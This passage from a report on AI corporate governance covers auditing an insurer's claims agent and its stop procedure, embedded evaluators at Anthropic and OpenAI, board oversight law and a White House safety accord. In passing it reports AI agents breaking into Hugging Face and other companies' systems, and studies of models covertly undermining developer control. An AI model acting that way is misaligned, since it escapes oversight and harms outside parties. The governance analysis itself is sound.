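Schuett suggests at least two people and two to four weeks for a typical audit. The auditors can interview staff, redo a risk calculation themselves, or ask an engineer to break a rule and see whether anyone notices. He also wants them to report which controls work well and which are unnecessary. Managers may cooperate more readily with auditors who sometimes recommend removing a control.

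A finding should state what is wrong, why it matters and what the auditors recommend, followed by management's reply, an owner and a deadline. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a developer's routine deletion removed conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors rate the problem as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. Managers plan to revise their procedures, subject to legal review. The auditors will need evidence of the change before they close the finding.

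### An example: does the stop procedure work?

Suppose the insurer's auditors want to know whether staff can stop the claims agent as the written procedure describes. Two auditors spend two weeks on the audit. They turn each requirement into a check and have an engineer stand by during the live test in case something goes wrong.

| Requirement | What the auditors do | What they find |
|---|---|---|
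| Any claims supervisor can pause the agent | Ask ten of the forty supervisors, picked at random, to do it on a practice copy | Nine succeed; one lost her access when she changed teams |
| The agent stops everywhere within a minute | Compare the inventory with the vendor's invoices, then pause the agent unannounced on a quiet Sunday | The phone agent stops in 40 seconds; a copy answering web chats carries on |
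| Callers reach a person | Place test calls during the pause | Staff answer by day, but callers late at night hear a recording |
| The chief risk officer hears within an hour | Read the records of the last six pauses | Four messages arrived in time; the other two pauses have no record of any message |

Testing ten of the forty supervisors is enough to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of the forty were unable to pause the agent, a random sample of ten would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to show that every supervisor can pause the agent, and one of the ten could not.

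The serious finding is that nobody connected the web chat to the stop control when the claims systems team added it in March. If the agent began giving wrong answers about hail, a supervisor could press the stop button, see the phone lines go quiet and believe the problem was over while the agent kept answering customers in the web chat. OpenAI's staff overlooked a running model in much the same way in July.

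The head of motor claims agrees to connect the web chat within a month. Until then, supervisors get the number of an engineer who can switch it off by hand. He disputes the finding about night calls, because only a few people ring after midnight and he thinks a recording is good enough. His reply is legitimate, since an owner may accept a small risk. He signs his name to it, and the auditors report the disagreement to the board's audit committee.

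Six weeks later, the auditors pause the agent again without warning. An email saying "fixed" is not enough, because the team may have connected the chat on the test server and forgotten the live one. If the web chat still answers, the auditors return the finding to the committee as overdue. The claims team, not the auditors, should write the new stop procedure.

This audit covers whether the button works, but not whether a supervisor would notice in time that she should press it. The insurer would have to test that with drills.

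### Employees, hired specialists or both

The insurer probably has auditors who understand controls but not language models. A developer has the opposite problem. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the work.

| | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the company and work inside its security | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
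| Employees plus outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with scarce skills | Someone must settle who owns each finding |
| An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks more independent | Must receive more secrets, and may also sell the company other services |

They favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. Companies can change the mix of in-house and outside staff over time. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced team to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house one. Schuett suggests that a developer start with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors. For the insurer, one specialist hired for two weeks a year might be enough.

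The chief audit executive should report to the audit committee and keep senior management informed without letting it interfere. Someone also has to check the auditors, and Schuett proposes a review by the company about once a year and by outsiders every two or three years. An engineer who moves into the audit team should wait before auditing controls she helped build.

Gomez and colleagues leave some difficult questions open, including which staffing arrangement suits a company with such dangerous secrets. Even with a good reporting line, an internal auditor still works for the company and normally can't publish a finding without its permission. The public would have to take the company's word that the audit took place and went well.

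### How much an outside audit can establish

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies whether models covertly pursue their own goals, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

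*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's claims and practices, with secure access to non-public information. An auditor who examines only the flagship chatbot could miss an internal model with weaker safeguards. A developer might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

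The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident the auditor can be, whether the verdict is good or bad.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
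| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Also samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, safety communications and relevant staff | Very elaborate deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
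| 4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report finding no sign, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release process for that system. Only levels 3 and 4 are meant to deal with a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

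The costs are rough estimates. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or the nonprofit research lab Transluce, all of which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are still useful because readers can use them to ask how thorough an assessor was before they trust the result.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The resulting agreements differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

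| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people with company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture |
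| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publishes independently | Confidential information |
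| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | One public report | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internals of models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

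OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. At Anthropic, METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees, and wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed list. Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks OpenAI chose good partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's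 pledge.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. The public won't see Transluce's full findings, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them, so someone other than the executives will see them.

Under another restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an evaluator from reporting a careless remark as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account of a failure out of the report if no document records it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right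 to explain such limits essential.

#### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter even under the better terms. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company, who held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff.

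The estimate depends heavily on METR's method. Scores on Anthropic's own index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits how well readers can check the final judgement.

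A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted details could speed up other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy might justify not publishing the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence.

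Byrne has the better argument. Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members or their advisers read the report on its premises. Another evaluator could also repeat METR's analysis under the same confidentiality terms. Otherwise, outsiders would be trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't check the analysis.

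### How independent are the assessors?

Money is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its report, though it accepted free use of AI models, mainly to analyse data. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a fee that does not depend on the verdict is a problem, because an auditor who wants next year's contract may avoid upsetting the client. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

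Unpaid assessors avoid that problem but may still worry about losing access. A small nonprofit that studies frontier models has only a few companies to study, and any of them can cut off its access. An assessor can limit this pressure by promising beforehand to publish what it asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce has done.

The choice of what to audit can matter as much as payment. OpenAI selected the training run that METR examines, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can therefore pursue suspicious findings inside that run but not beyond it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their scope when they find cause for concern, because a company can otherwise pass a narrow audit while its worst problem goes unexamined.

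An assessor may also have helped to design what it assesses. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming, and now has to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine control. The earlier work gives Apollo useful expertise, and testing a method is different from inventing it. But if the new assessment found that the earlier tests had missed something, Apollo would have to criticise its own work. Goodfire is a clearer case because it will help OpenAI's researchers improve their training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. That may be the most useful thing Goodfire can do, but someone else should audit the result.

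Good questions from a reviewer can lead a company to change the document under review. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both reviews with an account of the differences, so readers can see its original assessment.

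Personal ties are harder to remove. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and METR is too close to the company. The last point draws on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that the law would generally consider an accountant to have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

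One argument against strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the people who understand these systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company, while people with ties to it could do narrow technical jobs if they disclosed those ties. METR's conduct is also some evidence that it was not mainly trying to please Anthropic. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic was right about its own warning threshold, and it disclosed how much of its key evidence the company removed.

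Gyges is right, though, that assessors who work inside a company by invitation lack authority. They can inform the public and embarrass the company, but they cannot make it stop what it is doing. Gyges's article came out a month before Anthropic published its terms, which gave up any veto over METR's reports, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

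### Can the auditors keep up?

Auditors usually return to a high-risk area about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will last four months, slightly longer than the time between releases. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, findings about the company's models go out of date about twice as fast as they would have two years ago.

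Auditors can match the schedule to the subject, because auditing everything more often would exhaust the staff who answer their questions, often the same people who work on safety. A yearly visit may be enough for the rules on who approves a release. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and software can monitor access logs continuously. Even a rapid review typically takes six to eight weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit opinion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse automatically when any of these changes.

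The shortage of skilled people is also a problem, and access alone won't make up for it. METR's report on Anthropic's speed took about 28 person-weeks and answered essentially one question. Expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, said Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is itself in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, but her point is sound. If a second team can't rerun a test, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the testers.

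Auditors will have to use AI for much of the reading, preferably a model from a rival of the company they are auditing, if that company lets them share its records with the rival. They should also reread a random sample of the records themselves.

When internal auditors and outside assessors can't examine every system, they should publish a list of the ones they did not examine. The company could then give those systems fewer permissions until someone examines them.

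## What the board must know and decide

If the head of motor claims never connects the web chat to the stop control, the chief operating officer can overrule or dismiss him, and the chief executive can do the same to the chief operating officer. Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so it is the last body inside the company that can stop a bad decision. The remaining checks are shareholders, who usually vote once a year and see little in between, and then regulators and courts.

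### What a board can do that managers can't

Managers shouldn't decide how much harm from their own product is acceptable. The board should set a limit, preferably as a number of people harmed. Suppose the claims agent handles 40,000 claims a year and recommends refusing 4,000. If 1 per cent of those recommendations are wrong and adjusters catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 28 customers a year lose money the insurer owes them. Directors who would have accepted a 1 per cent error rate may object when they see how many customers it affects. If they will accept only ten, adjusters have to catch three errors in four, and the board has to pay for the extra reviewers. The head of motor claims can still choose the agent's error rate, as long as the number of customers harmed stays within the board's limit.

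A board should also know how long a pause the company can pay for before it needs one. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on executives' pay. For the insurer, the main cost would be staff to answer the phones. A frontier developer has far more at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand, though the bills don't all fall due at once.

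A board's power to replace executives is harder to use than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and gave the public almost no explanation. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that may have to remove a chief executive needs someone ready to take over and evidence it can show employees.

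Directors can also hear from auditors with no managers in the room. The insurer's risk committee could reserve twenty minutes of every meeting for this. If the session is routine, the chief audit executive can get one without making an accusation.

### What has to reach the board, and when

Directors depend for information on the executives they are supposed to judge, and bad news may not reach them. If four managers in turn must pass it on, and each does so 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the board only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Fortune (2026), former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them.

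A committee should therefore choose the figures it wants and get some of them from people who don't report to the executive concerned. The insurer's risk committee might ask for the following.

| Information | When | Who brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals found, with an estimate of those nobody found, against the board's limit | Every quarter | Chief risk officer |
| Systems in the top risk tier, their owners, and any approvals that have lapsed | Every quarter | Chief risk officer |
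| Overdue audit findings, and systems nobody has examined | Every quarter, in private | Chief audit executive |
| Concerns from employees, and what happened to them | Every quarter | Whoever runs the reporting channel |
| A written objection that the chief operating officer wants to overrule | Before the decision takes effect | The objector and the chief operating officer |
| Serious harm to a customer, a system that staff could not stop, or an emergency override of a control | Within a day | Chief risk officer |
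| A concern about the chief executive | At once, to the audit committee's chair | Whoever receives it |

The items in the last three rows can't wait for a scheduled meeting. If the board meets quarterly, the next meeting after an incident will be about six weeks away on average. OpenAI's agents started using their message board in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so all of this could have happened between two meetings.

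Long reports can also keep directors ignorant, since a serious finding on page 212 may go unread. The insurer's committee could limit the quarterly report to five pages, with the worst results first, and read a few raw transcripts alongside it. Gregory's *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens* describes a framework from the National Association of Corporate Directors that recommends discussing AI at every board meeting and hearing from risk experts both inside and outside the company. The outside experts matter more because they have less reason to reassure the board.

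### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide much of what directors owe their companies. The leading case on oversight concerns Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. In 1996, the judge approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for alerting them to such problems. He also wrote that the shareholders' claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

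Under the test that developed from the case, a plaintiff must show either that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, she must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not merely careless. She sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. First, though, she usually has to convince the court, with specific facts, that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members, and many claims fail at this stage.

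*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim against directors for failed oversight could survive a motion to dismiss. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had seen evidence of contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. Blue Bell answered that it complied with food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not amount to board-level monitoring of a risk so central to the business.

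Lawyers now give boards similar advice about AI. Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, wrote in 2025 that a company should assign any "mission-critical" safety or compliance risk from AI to a board committee, and that the committee's charter, agendas and minutes should reflect this. She also quotes Leo Strine, the former chief justice who wrote the *Marchand* opinion, who urged directors in a speech that June to use AI only in ways they understand and to consider how customers might misuse what their company sells. Paying claims correctly is about as central to an insurer as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell, so an insurer's board would be unwise to leave oversight of the claims agent entirely to managers.

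Courts apply the duty most readily when a company has broken the law. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. Directors who ignore reports of unlawful refusals are therefore more exposed to liability than directors who ignore frightening capability test results when no rule has been broken. New laws may narrow that gap. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it violates its own governance framework, so ignoring evidence of a violation would probably look more like ignoring lawbreaking.

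The law also limits whose interests a board may serve. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, discusses *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware ruling from July 2026. It held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that wealth against other people's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations. But under Delaware's statute, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by an AI system cannot do so on that basis.

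The duty also requires effort rather than success, so a board could satisfy much of it with a committee that meets and takes minutes but changes nothing. Directors who want to prevent harm need a body that can get results. The leading developers have tried different designs for such a body.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company and appoints its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised when it restructured, including the powers of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is meant to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions.

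The committee has used its powers. In 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not explain when or why, so outsiders can't tell whether these were hard decisions, but few safety bodies have a record of even this much intervention.

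The committee has strong expertise. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and another member, Paul Nakasone, used to run US Cyber Command. Its independence is weaker. Altman left the committee in 2024, but at the time of the restructuring every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026, OpenAI had not named one, but it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

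Getting information may be the biggest problem. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives, but if executives don't tell the board about a warning, he won't learn of it this way. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of the early signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff helping it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that it is the company that ensures safety. If the other directors share that view, the committee may be reluctant to demand evidence the company hasn't offered.

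The right of approval also depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published. Courts usually award compensation for a broken contract, and that would be of little use to a nonprofit trying to stop a release. The nonprofit could instead remove the company's directors, but most of the people voting would be those same directors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body the power to choose directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company described five members with no financial stake in the company who would eventually select most of the board. The idea is that directors who owe their seats to the trust will be less afraid of investors.

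Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reported that critics think public ownership will test the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, divides the votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
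|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9 per cent of the vote between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote, including directors the trust does not elect |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
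| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to Sharma, an outside shareholder who thinks someone is violating the trust agreement can sue only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The company, the founders' holding company and the trustees who vote can also enforce the agreement, but they may be the ones violating it.

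A vacant board seat can matter as much as a legal clause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the offering. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break ties, so the trust could have lost a vote even if all its directors agreed.

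The trustees are more independent of the company than OpenAI's committee, because they hold no equity and choose their own successors, but they have less expertise in AI. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust needs people who can stand up to a chief executive, but at least one trustee should also be able to tell when a risk assessment is weak.

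Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. Its clearest direct power over releases is its say over Risk Reports that rely heavily on the marginal risk argument. In other cases, the trust would have to replace its directors or persuade them to intervene, and the launch could happen first. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety. The committee could act faster if it had a clear right to halt a release.

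### Advisory ethics boards

An ethics board advises a company's directors or managers but usually can't give them orders. Google set up an ethics board called the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Employees objected to two members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company. Another member resigned, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

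Better appointments might have saved that council, but they don't give an oversight body power over the company's decisions. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The board had met officially twice a year. A public resignation can embarrass a company, but each member can resign only once, and their successors may be more agreeable.

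Some boards can make binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board does so for content on Facebook and Instagram under a contract, and Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust, so the company can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget. A 2023 study of how to design AI ethics boards recommends such indirect funding. It adds that a right attached to a special class of stock, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, is usually easier to enforce than a contract. The study says ethics boards mostly support or duplicate work that other parts of a company already do, but argues that an extra safeguard is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

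| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Typical outside ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | One member clearly separate from the company in 2025 | No equity; trustees choose their successors | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
| Expertise | Strong in machine learning and cybersecurity | Strong in public institutions, thin in AI | Whatever the company recruits |
| Information | Chair sees what the company's board sees; no known staff | Receives Risk Reports, usually after the decision | What the company chooses to share |
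| Power to stop a release | Direct | Approval in marginal-risk cases; otherwise through directors | None |

OpenAI's design is the best of the three for stopping a particular release, if the committee gets its own staff and hears from auditors directly. Anthropic's is better at protecting directors from investors over many years. A company could use both, with a trust that elects independent directors and a committee of those directors that can halt a launch. The insurer needs neither a trust nor an ethics board. Its risk committee can already have the claims agent taken off the phones, though it might invite a consumer advocate to comment on the refusal rules.

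### For and against founder control

The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but the founders control almost every other shareholder vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that ordinary shareholders generally can't change the outcome, however they vote. The founders lose this control only after the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days.

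The argument for secure founder control is that safety sometimes costs money now and pays off later or never, and founders whose votes are secure can hold back a model without fearing that investors will replace them. They may also command more loyalty than outside directors, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. The record of outside guardians is short and not encouraging. According to Fortune's account of a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, three companies have given a mission guardian power to override investors. One of these arrangements ended in failure, OpenAI's broke down once, and Anthropic's has not yet faced a comparable test. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are a reason not to rely on guardians alone.

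Investors have not obviously suffered from founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But stronger founders may have been able to demand better terms, and share prices don't measure harm to other people.

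The argument against giving founders secure voting control is that it protects reckless founders as well as careful ones, so nobody can remove those who turn out to be wrong. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk holds about 42 per cent of the financial claim on SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but more than 80 per cent of the votes. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's filing, which emphasises a model it held back, with SpaceX's, which presented Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users flexibility. The founders of both companies have firm control and have used it to make very different choices.

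Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and they would keep their votes after doing so. The pledge reduces their financial reason to rush a release, but they would also bear less of the loss if they ran the company badly.

The case for founder control is therefore strongest as a defence against shareholders who want a faster launch. But a committee that the founders can't dismiss or outvote should have the final say on whether their model is safe. At Anthropic, the trust is the closest to such a committee, and its influence will grow as founders leave. One of its five seats was empty in October, which gives the trustees a chance to appoint someone who has spent a career testing AI systems.

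## Pledges, standards and laws that hold companies to these arrangements

A board that sets up a safety committee can usually abolish it, unless someone outside the company obliges it to keep one. The obligation may come from a public promise, a customer's contract, a certificate or a law. These differ greatly in how much they require and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

### The White House accord

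On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

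Under the two-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks. The first is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems. Three signatories had reported such break-ins over the summer. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them. This is roughly the three lines model with an outside assessor added.

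The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines.

| Layer | What each company has promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
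| Internal checking team | Form it by 31 December | How many people it needs and what they can stop |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December | Who qualifies, what they examine and when they finish |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January | What "independent" means, and whether the committee can halt a release |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing these deadlines. Nobody is responsible for enforcing them either. The task force negotiated the deadlines, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

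Leaving independence undefined may matter as much as having no penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls and limit what it examines, while the other might let an assessor with no ties to the company examine anything. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that exclude less qualified competitors, but she is right that the commitment allows this difference.

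The order of the deadlines also causes a problem. The companies have until the end of January to put their minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have little to audit against for a month. The board committees aim to meet by the end of January too. Even a limited audit can take months, so most committees will probably have little evidence at their first review beyond what company staff tell them.

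Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because outside evaluators already work with them. But if those arrangements count towards the accord, OpenAI could meet its December deadline with an assessor it had already chosen, on terms it had already set.

#### Can a voluntary pledge have consequences?

A company can face legal action if it lies about keeping a pledge. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when nobody had looked at them, consumer protection officials could sue it for deception, and investors might sue too. California's case against OpenAI, over the company's assurances about testing, relies on a similar idea. But such a lawsuit would punish the false announcement rather than the missing audit. A company that broke its pledge but admitted in January that it had not found an auditor would probably have acted lawfully.

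Governments can also pressure companies without a formal rule. In August, the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that such a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. Its main example is the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic.

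Such pressure may well change what companies do, but it is a poor substitute for a published rule. Outsiders can't tell what standard a company had to meet, whether it did, or whether officials treated its rivals the same way. An official could also use the threat of punishment to get something unrelated to safety.

### California's SB 53

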